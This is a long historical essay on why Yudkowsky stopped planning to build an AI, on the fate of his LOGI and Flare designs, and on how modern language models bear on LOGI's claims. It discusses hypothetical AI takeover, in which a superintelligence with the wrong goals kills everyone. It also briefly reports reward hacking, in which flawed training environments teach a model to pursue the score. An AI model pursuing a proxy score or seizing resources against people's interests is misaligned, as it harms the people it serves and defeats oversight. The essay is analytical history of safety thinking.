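Yudkowsky gave up the plan to write an AI because he came to believe that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, and that he didn't know enough to get the goals right. He explained this in a series of essays in September 2008, where he was scathing about his 1997 ideas and his eagerness to start coding, but much less definite about LOGI. His three main essays on the subject don't mention Flare.

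Yudkowsky dated his change of mind from memory. In "My Naturalistic Awakening", which *[SEQ RERUN] My Naturalistic Awakening* dates to 25 September 2008, he admitted that he couldn't bear to reread his old work and wasn't sure what order things had happened in, "let alone what year". Five days later, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) put the change in late 2002. But on 9 December that year, in a message that a reader quoted under the essay, he was still explaining why the institute had specialised in AI, and said he would gladly offer ideas for enhancing human intelligence instead, but only to somebody with at least a hundred million dollars a year to spend. If the late 2002 date is right, the change must have come very late in the year or taken a while to show.

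### The argument of 1997

In 1997 Yudkowsky thought he had an inescapable argument for building a superintelligence without first deciding what it should value. He reconstructed it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Nobody knows whether life has a meaning. If it has none, all outcomes are equally good and no choice matters. Let p be the probability that life does have a meaning, and G the gain from building a superintelligence in that case. The expected gain is

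p × G + (1 − p) × 0 = pG

Yudkowsky argued that however small p is, it can't turn a gain into a loss, so people should act as if life has a meaning. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to find out what it was, so he thought people needed something smarter than themselves to find it. His answer to anyone who warned that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity was that either this was the right thing to do, or nothing was right, and then building the AI couldn't be wrong.

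The arithmetic is correct, but he had assumed that G was positive. He left out the possibility that killing everyone is wrong and the superintelligence does it anyway, because he took for granted that any mind that worked out what was right would feel compelled to do it. A reader of his essays later offered a counterexample in which a gnome sits inside a superintelligence and changes every goal from maximising value to minimising it. In LOGI's formula for desirability, this means replacing u with −u. The AI predicts the future as well as before, but it now pursues whatever it used to avoid, so intelligence alone can't have made it moral.

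The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Yudkowsky on a mailing list as early as 6 December 1998 that an AI could be highly intelligent without being motivated to act morally. Yudkowsky also knew the standard argument that facts and logic can't yield an "ought" unless one starts with another "ought". He answered that the same reasoning would prove that nothing exists, since real things come only from other real things. He concluded that morality, existence and consciousness were three "hard problems", probably linked and beyond human understanding. He suspected that consciousness involved new physics, perhaps with small loops in time. By 2008 he regarded all this as an attempt to plan around something he didn't understand.

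Yudkowsky recalled that he was good at finding flaws in arguments but didn't look as hard for them in his own. His clever excuse for not defining "intelligence" or "morality" was that earlier philosophers and AI researchers had produced precise definitions that missed the point. Stating his argument more exactly would have exposed the assumption about compulsion.

Yudkowsky gave up the belief that benevolence would come automatically in stages. By June 2001, when he finished "Creating Friendly AI", he was working out how to design a benevolent AI, but he still thought of this as a precaution. If programmers didn't know whether one design would be Friendly, they ought to choose another that they knew would be. He was not yet sure that a superintelligence could do something as pointless as turning everything within reach into paperclips. In late 2002 he concluded that programmers who didn't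 know how to make an AI Friendly would probably fail. Someone who had followed his work at the time commented in 2008 that most of the change had happened about a year earlier than Yudkowsky remembered, and recalled intense relief when "Creating Friendly AI" came out. The commenter may have meant the earlier change, when he accepted that Friendliness needed work.

### Intelligence as optimisation

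The idea that changed Yudkowsky's mind came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The story included a physical effect that forced a particular outcome to happen. If C had to happen, so did B, which led to C, and A, which led to B. The effect didn't think or want anything, but it reliably produced unlikely results, as evolution and human intelligence do. LOGI had contrasted those two because intelligence can look ahead and evolution can't. Yudkowsky now asked what all three had in common. He decided that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible", and called anything that does this an optimisation process.

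Ten numbered cards can lie in 3,628,800 different orders. A machine that always leaves them in ascending order narrows those possibilities to one. It can do this without wanting ascending order, and with slightly different instructions it would produce any other order just as reliably. Yudkowsky now thought of an AI in this way. Information comes in from the senses, a model predicts where each possible action would lead, and a utility function gives each outcome a value. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer the world toward different outcomes.

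LOGI already contained most of this. Its formula has a place for intrinsic value and doesn't restrict what a programmer can put there. But Yudkowsky came to picture it differently. He could imagine an AI realising that its goals weren't what its programmers had meant as long as he thought of a goal as something in a mind, but the idea no longer made sense to him when he thought about something that merely narrows down the future. Some readers objected that minds don't have to maximise a fixed quantity. He replied that he obviously didn't think humans did, and that some problems in Friendly AI were hard to describe in those terms, but he stood by the insight.

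He then applied it to his 1997 design. He concluded that, to the extent the design was coherent enough to do anything, it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. He didn't set out the steps, and one reader complained about this. Presumably the AI, which was supposed to discover its own purpose, would have started by collecting things useful for almost any purpose, and would have kept collecting them if there was no purpose to discover.

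This verdict doesn't automatically apply to the AI in LOGI, because the result would have depended on which supergoal the programmers chose and whether they managed to specify it. In 2002 Yudkowsky was no longer planning to build the 1997 design, but the discovery still mattered because he had gone six years without noticing that the design was fatal.

### Not ready to write code

Yudkowsky decided that he had to stop and say that he didn't yet know how to build an AI. He tried not to make his mistake easier to accept by telling himself that he had almost destroyed the world, which would have flattered him, or that he had never come close because he had no code. He had fully intended to write the code, and in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he compared this to planning to build a gun, load it and fire it at his own head.

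Yudkowsky had known in 1997 that his ideas were only a best guess, but he thought that was good enough because so many lives were at stake and nanotechnology might arrive first. By 2008 he thought people could work with vague ideas while looking for better ones, but that nobody should build a superintelligence on them, because a good excuse for not checking an idea doesn't make it safe.

This is persuasive, but it doesn't settle the matter, because he had believed that waiting was deadly too. A danger from nanotechnology wouldn't make an AI easier to get right, but he still had to weigh one danger against the other. His answer depends on how unlikely an ill-understood AI is to turn out well. He had come to think that its designers were aiming at a tiny target, and he compared people who wanted to go ahead anyway to people who ask how he can be so sure they won't win the lottery. If the odds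 are that bad, waiting is better even when it is very risky, but his old argument for haste would regain much of its force if a rough design had a reasonable chance.

He gave several reasons for having taken so long, one of which was status. Other AI researchers respected people who had code, or who at least said they were ready to write some as soon as they had funding. If you admit you aren't ready, he wrote, "your status drops like a depleted uranium balloon." He thought he had mostly been afraid of losing the right to say he was ready, both because of what others would think and because he had absorbed the same attitude himself. He may also have been reluctant to lose momentum towards a Singularity he considered necessary.

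Goertzel commented under the essay that trying to understand AI before building it was already commonly called "theoretical AI research", and that a fair number of academics did it. That weakens Yudkowsky's claim that the position he needed didn't exist. But Yudkowsky meant people who intended to build a general AI themselves and said openly what they still didn't know, and there may have been very few of those.

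Yudkowsky thought the deepest reason was that he hadn't really believed he could fail. He always wore a seat belt because he knew he could die, but he had grown up thinking the future was indestructible. When he accepted that nanotechnology could kill everyone, he still believed that if humanity survived, the Singularity would follow and go well. When he accepted that Friendly AI was a problem, he treated failure as a possibility in an argument, not as something that might happen to him. He had also told people that careful projects would lose to careless ones. He now suspected that those who said this could vividly imagine a rival winning, but not their own AI killing six billion people.

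Yudkowsky presented all this as a decision about safety, but the institute may have had little choice. LOGI lacked algorithms for most of what its AI was supposed to do, and the institute was poor. In May 2004, according to its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice*, the institute was looking for donors to match contributions of up to $10,000, and the first had pledged $2,000. All the money was for a "subsistence salary" so that Yudkowsky could continue his research on the theory of Friendly AI. Even if he had remained as confident as he was in 2001, he probably could not have hired a team.

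### What he said about LOGI and Flare

In "My Naturalistic Awakening", Yudkowsky said that in LOGI, his paper on how to build an AI, he had been writing about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence, "though at the time, I thought I was writing about AI". A reader named Emil Gilliam had made a similar complaint soon after the draft came out, pointing out that Yudkowsky's view of AI looked very like his view of human intelligence.

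In 2002 Yudkowsky called the alternative "Completely Alien Mind Design" and told Gilliam that human engineers probably couldn't build such a mind because they wouldn't understand it while building it. In 2008 he dismissed this as an excuse. He argued that people who really understand something can usually rearrange it into almost any shape, and that people suppose a flying machine needs feathers when they don't understand flight.

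The comparison implies that LOGI followed the human mind because Yudkowsky didn't understand intelligence well enough to depart from it. This is a little unfair to the lower levels, where he had proposed a sense for program code and a form of memory designed for fast chips. But it does apply to the five levels themselves, which he took from human thinking without considering whether an AI might have different ones. He criticised the theory's starting point and how limited his view had been, but he didn't say that the theory was false, identify a level that was wrong, or withdraw the arguments about semantic networks, concept kernels or learning "five".

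*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticizes these essays for explaining why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about AI's goals, but not why he had been so confident of his technical ideas. Its author was relying on memory and a quick skim of the essays, but the criticism is mostly right, although the remark about feathers is an exception. Someone who read only the 2008 essays might conclude that his early designs were too dangerous to build, without learning whether they would have worked.

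Yudkowsky came closest to taking back Flare in a discussion under the institute's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, from around 2009. Readers were making fun of an old plan to write the AI in Java. He said he had wanted a language that was fast, thoroughly tested, able to run on many processors and, above all, not C++. He had also expected a much larger program. He now thought that anyone who could write an AI could write the code parts in C, "because AI is not a coding problem". He didn't mention Flare, which he had called "necessary" in 2001, but if C is good enough, an AI project doesn't need an annotative language.

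He also kept one of the main ideas behind both designs. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he still expected a small team with some deep new insights to create an AI clever enough to reprogram itself and set off an intelligence explosion. He had changed his mind about whether he was ready to build such a seed AI.

### Which years did he disown?

Yudkowsky's general disclaimers don't settle whether he disowned LOGI, because he gave different cutoff dates. His website told readers to treat anything from "2001 or earlier" as the work of a different person with the same name. One version said that 2002 and 2003 were "an iffy call". A later version left that out and added that he did not share this earlier person's opinions. Elsewhere he has declared everything from 2002 or earlier obsolete.

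The Flare pages and "Creating Friendly AI" date from 2001, so all of these disclaimers cover them. LOGI dates from April 2002, which is after the website's main cut-off but within its doubtful period, and only the broadest disclaimer clearly covers it. A disclaimer based on a date can't show which ideas Yudkowsky rejected. For example, he marked "The Plan to Singularity" obsolete in 2000 because a seed AI looked easier to build, which is the opposite of his later reason for stopping.

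Yudkowsky's treatment of the paper doesn't suggest that he had repudiated it. He let Springer publish LOGI in 2007, five years after his change of mind. The institute's website still had his 2002 draft, with the book's old title, in April 2009, though that could easily have been neglect. A reader who saw the disclaimer asked him which ideas he had abandoned and what had replaced them, since most of his important writing on AI seemed to be old.

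### LOGI's successor

LOGI's replacement appears in a recruiting text called "So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer", which *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* quotes at length. The institute planned to use "not LOGI, LOGI's successor", a theory that Yudkowsky called considerably deeper than the one online. He expected it to save time and allow a smaller team, but the team members would have to be brilliant. He thought the theory of AI was a lot easier than the practice, so anyone who could master the new theory should have had no trouble with LOGI. He knew people who had understood LOGI at the first attempt and still weren't good enough to work on the project.

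He thus considered LOGI shallow compared with what came next, but still good preparation for it. He doesn't say in the quoted passages what the successor was. It may have been the account of optimisation he had developed in late 2002, which had a model, possible actions and a utility function. That would explain why he called the new theory deeper, but it is a guess.

The date of the text matters because it might show him planning to build after he had said he wasn't ready. It can't be earlier than April 2002, when LOGI went online. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* dates it to 2005 at the latest, while readers in the discussion about Java placed it in about 2002. If it dates from mid-2002, he may have changed his mind within months. If it is later, he was looking for programmers for a project he didn't yet know how to carry out. Recruiting at that stage would be compatible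 with not being ready, because he later recalled that he had expected coding to start "in a few years", a phrase he followed with "HAH!".

The text deterred more people than intended. Several readers said it had put them off the institute altogether, because they thought the institute needed only donors and genius programmers. Yudkowsky answered that the requirements applied only to the final programming team, and that the document needed updating.

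### Shane Legg's objection

Legg, who had suggested the name "Artificial General Intelligence" and would co-found the AI company DeepMind in 2010, challenged the new strategy in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. As he understood it, Yudkowsky wanted an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI before building a powerful AI. Legg thought this was risky for two reasons. Someone working on Friendliness without a concrete design for an AI would probably miss important things. Solving Friendliness would also probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that did them in that order would be unlikely to finish first.

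Yudkowsky replied that Friendly AI wasn't a separate problem from AI. It was AI research with many possible designs ruled out as unstable. "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI", he wrote, so nobody could build the rest and add Friendliness later. He said he had already worked out a handful of basic problems that looked certain to be fatal, and that other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those, arguing that someone else would win if they delayed. He thought people had to stop thinking about rivals and time pressure before they could see what the problem required.

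Legg accepted the description of Friendly AI, but said it didn't change his point. He argued that the institute was one small group among many, and was trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. He thought somebody else would therefore probably build an AI first, and then the institute's work was unlikely to affect humanity's future. A reader, Vladimir Nesov, had already objected that there is no point in building an AI sooner unless it leads to a good outcome. Another agreed that Legg might be right about the race, and said "we're all doomed" if he was.

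Nesov's answer is a good reason for the institute not to build a careless AI, but it doesn't give the institute a way to influence the people who do. Yudkowsky didn't really answer Legg's first point either. He explained why safety has to be part of the design, which makes it more important to have a design to study. If LOGI's successor was that design, the institute's critics couldn't examine it. Legg has so far been right about the race, as DeepMind and other companies have built powerful AI while the institute has not.

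### From building to theory

The institute didn't immediately give up the idea of building an AI. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, written before the institute changed its name in 2013, describes working towards its own development team as a key part of its strategy, though the author didn't think this was obviously the right way for humanity to succeed. Preparing for such a team would be useful even if the institute later decided against forming one, because the preparation would make the organisation more effective and attract capable people.

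In the meantime, the institute's work was mostly theoretical. Its call for visiting fellows asked for academic papers on questions such as how fast an AI might take off, the economics of writing AI software, and which kinds of goals could easily arise. According to *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, the institute wanted young researchers because much of the work required new mathematics, and it thought young people were better at inventing it, more open to radical ideas and less tied to careers. Its staff now described Friendly AI as mostly a mathematical problem, although many of the questions were still philosophical and had to be stated precisely before they could be solved.

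One of these questions, which came directly from the plan for a seed AI, is how an AI that rewrites itself can be sure that the new version is safe. A test can show that a new memory routine is faster, but not that an AI will still have the same goals in situations nobody has tested. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff circulated a draft about using proofs to establish that the new version is safe. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and is deciding whether to build a successor that reasons by the same rules. It could justify trusting the successor by proving that whatever the successor proves is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove that everything provable by its own rules is true. The AI would therefore need another reason to trust a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does.

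LOGI had treated self-improvement mainly as a question of whether the AI would be intelligent enough to find the next improvement. Here the problem remained even if the AI was assumed to have unlimited intelligence, and researchers could work on it without writing code.

In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a supporter asked which of the institute's past projects were justifiable failures given what it knew at the time, and what those projects showed about its competence to carry out the next ones.

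## Which of the design's claims has later AI supported or contradicted?

Nobody built the mind that LOGI describes, so modern AI can't show whether the whole design would have worked. But LOGI also made claims about what any AI would need, and a single working system that lacks one of those features disproves the claim that AI needs it. Supporting such a claim is harder, because a system may have a feature that LOGI said was necessary but succeed for other reasons.

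### One process or many

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are language models, which companies train in two stages. In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this stage in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the one that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

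LOGI advised against relying on methods like these. Yudkowsky accepted that neural networks could learn any problem that was smooth enough for the available computing power, but wrote that "standalone algorithms are not substitutes for intelligence". He expected programmers to design many specialised parts. Companies connect their models to search engines and files that serve as memory, but the models get most of their general ability from training, and neither training stage includes a theory of how concepts or plans work. This is strong evidence against the claim that programmers must design a mind part by part.

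It doesn't follow that one process is enough. The figures below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's detailed report on Kaplan's article. The capability score is Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
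| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed but the score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, yet it scored below both o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning evidently added something that prediction had not. That fits LOGI's motto, "Necessary but not sufficient". But it gives little support to the idea of a supersystem, because reinforcement learning is also a general method that programmers can apply to almost any task.

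Later AI has given more support to LOGI's claims about deliberation. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 write out steps before answering, and these resemble the sequences of thoughts that Yudkowsky considered central to intelligence. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since such models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But LOGI had the AI learning to perceive first, then to form concepts and think, with conversation perhaps much later, whereas language models started with words.

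Another kind of evidence comes from comparing models across tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a single capability number, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Their formula for a model's score on a test is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α is 2, a model half a unit better scores 73 per cent. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. For tests with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81 per cent of the variation on average.

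Models that are good at some things are mostly good at others too, although Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted at coding and worse on a test that involves images. This might suggest that intelligence doesn't consist of separate parts that each company builds well or badly, but a single number can predict many abilities even when they have different causes. For example, children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both increase with age, though neither causes the other. Newer models are similarly better at almost everything, partly because companies improve many things at once. A trained model may still contain many specialised parts, but LOGI was wrong that people would have to design them.

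### Learned senses

LOGI proposed that programmers write the AI's senses and that the AI learn its concepts. Later AI has supported the proposal about concepts, since nobody writes a modern model's concept of a butterfly by hand, but has contradicted the one about senses. Since the early 2010s, the best image-recognition programs have been neural networks that learn their own feature detectors from examples. The first layers often learn to detect edges, much as the visual cortex does, and later layers detect more complicated shapes. Programmers still make some decisions, such as how to divide an image into patches and how to connect the layers.

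Yudkowsky had described something very similar in the brain. In his definition of the sensory level, human genes specify "an initial tiling pattern and a self-wiring algorithm", and exposure to the world determines the rest. An engineer could describe an image-recognition network in almost the same words. Although he had a reasonable account of how a sensory system could learn, Yudkowsky wanted programmers to specify this level of an AI directly, using what they already knew.

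LOGI lists things that networks of neurons do naturally, including completing partial patterns, noticing similarities, finding clusters and improving with training. Yudkowsky expected programmers to design replacements for these abilities, partly because ordinary chips had none of them built in. Later developers simulated large neural networks on graphics chips with thousands of small processors, and got most of the abilities without designing a separate mechanism for each.

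Image generators provide a test of LOGI's account of imagination. They can now produce a picture from a phrase such as "a triangular light bulb". Many of them start with random noise and remove a little at a time, guided by the words, and the broad layout usually settles before the details. Yudkowsky had also expected imagery to develop from large features to small ones. He thought repeatedly adjusting the whole image would be too slow for neurons, so he did not expect imagery to form that way, but the method has worked on computers.

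Models also don't seem to need a separate sense for each kind of environment. Ho and colleagues included the Visual Physics Comprehension Test, in which a model sees a drawing of a ball and some ramps and must predict where the ball will end up. The task is close to LOGI's world of billiard balls, but models attempt it with the same learned vision they use for photographs and documents.

### Tokens and what they mean

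Yudkowsky's criticism of semantic networks has held up best among his claims about methods. The leading systems of 2026 don't run on facts that people entered by hand. Even Ben Garfinkel, a critic of Yudkowsky's record, called Lenat's Cyc project a clear dead end.

But Yudkowsky went further in LOGI, arguing that leaving out the senses "leaves no raw material to work with", only arbitrary names. A language model that learns only from text is in this position. It receives each token as an arbitrary number, and a programmer could shuffle which number stands for which token before training without making the model any worse.

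The model can still learn a great deal, because text contains far more structure than a hand-built network. Suppose somebody renames "hamburger" G0025 and "chair" G0026. In a network with a dozen links, the two might be impossible to tell apart. In billions of sentences, people eat G0025 with chips and sit on G0026, and the other words in those sentences have similar patterns. In 2017 researchers at Facebook used such patterns to match English words with French ones, without giving the program a dictionary or any translated texts. The comparison with a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary had suggested that nearly the same task was hopeless.

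Yudkowsky was nevertheless right that a bare token is not a concept. He thought researchers should stop asking how to attach meaning to tokens and ask what "stuff" symbols are made of. A language model turns each token into a list of learned numbers, often thousands of them, and adjusts them according to the surrounding words. "Bank" therefore has a different representation next to "river" than next to "loan". These lists have the internal structure that LOGI said symbols needed, but they didn't have to come from the AI's own senses. The model learns from text, which contains much of what its writers learned through theirs.

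### Where should a young AI start?

This evidence also favours Goertzel, who had told Yudkowsky that a young AI could learn from the Internet. Yudkowsky had seen no way for it to progress from the simple patterns there to the complex ones. A language model learns common words and simple grammar first, and these help it find subtler patterns, so developers didn't need to start with a simple environment such as a billiard table.

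Simple worlds did produce impressive AI. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. At chess it beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. This supports Yudkowsky's point about Kasparov and Deep Blue, that good judgment about which moves to consider can make up for a great deal of search. AlphaZero also learned that judgment without a hand-written sense for the board. But it played only board games, and mastering them did not lead it towards general intelligence.

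Virtual environments returned at a later stage of training. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, where models that have already learned from text practise tasks. LOGI predicted that giving an AI the right experiences would take much of the work of building it, possibly more than programming. That looks like a good description of what companies like Anthropic do, even though their models already know a great deal when they enter the environments.

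LOGI's warning about badly designed lessons has also become more important, because a mistake that would have wasted a lesson in LOGI can now affect how a widely used model behaves. Yudkowsky noticed that an AI meant to learn "five" might learn how long it takes to look at five balls. Kaplan described a more serious version of this problem, in which a scoring flaw in even one environment can lead intensive training to amplify bad behaviour and teach the model to pursue the score itself. He linked some recently reported incidents to faulty environments.

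### Ideas, computing power and small teams

The institute believed that a small team with the right theory could build an AI on a modest cluster. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less one-sided than the usual reply that computing power turned out to matter more than ideas. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single training run.

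Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two causes. They assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is again a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. From three families of models, each with its own fixed method of training, they estimated k at 0.168. A tenfold increase in operations therefore adds about 0.39 to C. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.30 a year, so better algorithms alone would add almost as much in a year as ten times the computing power. Actual progress was about 0.55 a year, which would make algorithms responsible for slightly more than half.

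The training needed for a given level of ability fell about sixfold each year. This estimate is very uncertain and could range from no reduction to a fiftyfold one, depending on which family k comes from.

Even so, the numbers are not encouraging for the institute's plan. At 10^13 operations a second, the lower of Yudkowsky's figures for human-level intelligence, the cluster would need more than 300,000 years for a training run of 10^26 operations. Many Claude models were trained with far fewer operations, but even a run a hundred times smaller would take about 3,000 years. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, then after about seven years the cluster could do the equivalent of the larger run in one year.

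That calculation assumes that a good idea saves the same proportion of work on a small computer as on a large one, which is often false. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, replaced an older network called the LSTM. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that transformers needed about an eighth of the computing power of LSTMs to reach a modest standard of prediction, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that saves almost nothing in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. The institute's cluster could have done about 3 × 10^20 operations in a year. A team that had discovered today's best ideas in 2002 might have tested them, seen little benefit and given up.

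Finding the ideas also takes computing power. Kaplan called it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it to run experiments, produce artificial training data and do reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, which are chips designed for AI. Each can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so together they have well over a hundred million times the power of a cluster at Yudkowsky's lower figure. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

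Small teams can still have important ideas. Eight people wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, but they worked at Google and used its hardware, and much larger groups spent years turning their design into today's systems. The transformer was an idea about how to make a network learn efficiently, not a theory of what thoughts are made of. Yudkowsky was right to think that insight could substitute for a great deal of hardware, but there is much less evidence for his belief that the insight AI lacked was a theory of the mind.

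### The argument of 2022

In 2022 Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, used Flare and LOGI in an argument about how far to trust Yudkowsky, who had begun to say that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought some people were becoming more frightened than they needed to be because they trusted Yudkowsky's judgment. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he advised them to give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who was clever and had studied the subject for a long time.

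Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had been very confident about his early technical work, which had been of little clear use for AI development. Garfinkel had seen nothing significant that built on it. He also did not think that Yudkowsky's later essays about his mistakes, which dealt with safety, had accounted for that confidence. Another of Garfinkel's examples came from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson.

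Garfinkel acknowledged that he had deliberately picked poor predictions and that a fuller survey would be more favorable. He had not evaluated Flare or properly read LOGI, and he thought there was about an even chance that he would want to correct something in the essay. He could still fairly judge forecasts by their results, but he couldn't tell from those results which of LOGI's arguments were wrong, and some of them, such as the one against semantic networks, were right.

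Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, strongly disliked the essay. He compared citing the older examples to digging up somebody's high-school essays, and pointed out that Yudkowsky had repeatedly disowned his views from before 2002. The institute had called its forecast of an AI between 2005 and 2020 "only a guess", and Habryka didn't think 2020 had been a crazy date to suggest in 2000. He also believed someone could write a more damaging essay of the same kind about any other leading figure in effective altruism, the movement Garfinkel was writing for.

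Habryka's reply defends Yudkowsky well on Flare, which dates from 2001, and partly on the forecast. The forecast's dates were hedged, but they referred to the institute's own AI, and Yudkowsky was telling people that year that he had worked out how to build it. The reply is weakest on LOGI, which it didn't discuss. Yudkowsky was 22 when he released the LOGI draft in April 2002, and 27 when he let Springer publish it.

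Another reader answered Habryka that disowning a bad prediction doesn't remove it from a person's record. Habryka replied that it matters whether the person has learned from it. Garfinkel agreed that this was one of his main questions, but he hadn't been able to find anything where Yudkowsky discussed his early forecasts and what he learned from them. Habryka then quoted a later dialogue in which Yudkowsky recalls "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 had predicted a seed AI by 2020 and a nanotechnology war before 2015. Habryka read this as a plain admission of error. It at least admits that the dates were wrong, but the quoted passage doesn't mention LOGI or Flare.

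Gwern Branwen, who had called Flare ludicrous, defended LOGI. He argued that the paper wasn't wrong just because deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, looks different. According to Branwen, Yudkowsky never said that deep learning couldn't work, but said that it would be extremely dangerous when it did, and that anyone who wanted a provably safe AI would still have to deal with the issues in LOGI.

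Branwen is right that LOGI doesn't call neural networks useless, and its remark about available computing power leaves room for them to improve. But the paper is mainly about what makes a mind intelligent and says little about proving it safe. Branwen also wrote that Yudkowsky had foreseen how deep learning now works, with very simple, general designs, a few dozen lines long, solving problems in many fields. Whatever Yudkowsky believed later, LOGI warned researchers against looking for such designs.

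Garfinkel answered that he thought LOGI was probably wrong, mainly because nothing significant had come of it in about fifteen years, even though Yudkowsky had expected its successor to let a small group build a general AI. He didn't see it as the start of a promising path that was just slower than deep learning. He also had the impression that Yudkowsky had considered logical methods more powerful than deep learning, not just safer, but he was inclined to trust Branwen's knowledge of the old writings over his own. He conceded that Hanson hadn't done well either, because Hanson had favoured Cyc and put too much faith in having lots of different modules. LOGI's design reflects some of the same faith in modules.

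### What can the dispute settle?

The two sides disagreed, among other things, about whether LOGI describes minds correctly. Language models are good evidence against its claims about what every mind needs, but they provide little evidence about human minds, which develop differently. For example, LOGI's hypothesis that people imagine things by running their feature detectors in reverse could be true even if no AI ever works that way, and only psychologists and neuroscientists can test it.

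The lack of successors, which Garfinkel points out, is weaker evidence than it looks that nobody could have built the LOGI mind. LOGI itself complained that researchers had treated Eurisko as a failed hypothesis because they didn't reuse it. But Eurisko was a working program whose code was unavailable, while LOGI had no program to reuse. Anyone who wanted to build on the paper would first have had to invent the missing procedures for forming concepts and selecting thoughts. One reader tried to design LOGI's proposed sense for code, and people were still debating its arithmetic analogy in 2023, but neither produced a working AI. A developer today could fill many of LOGI's gaps with trained networks, and the result might work, but it would be hard to tell how much the five levels had contributed.

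Garfinkel cared most about what this implies for Yudkowsky's later forecasts. The early work is fair evidence that Yudkowsky could be very confident in an untested theory. It can't show how often he was wrong, because Garfinkel chose the examples for being wrong. Measuring that would take a complete list or a random sample of Yudkowsky's forecasts. Yudkowsky's warnings about AI also don't depend on LOGI, because an AI that a large company trains with the wrong goals could be just as dangerous if the theory of five levels is false.

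Branwen thought the record should also count in Yudkowsky's favour, because he had warned about AI when hardly anybody else did and many researchers had since moved towards his view. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky deserved credit for this, but not that it made him more reliable than the researchers who had moved. He imagined somebody who said in 2020 that there was a 50 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates, though they stayed much closer to zero. The person who gave the early warning might have seen something valuable that others had missed, but 50 per cent could still have been far too high.
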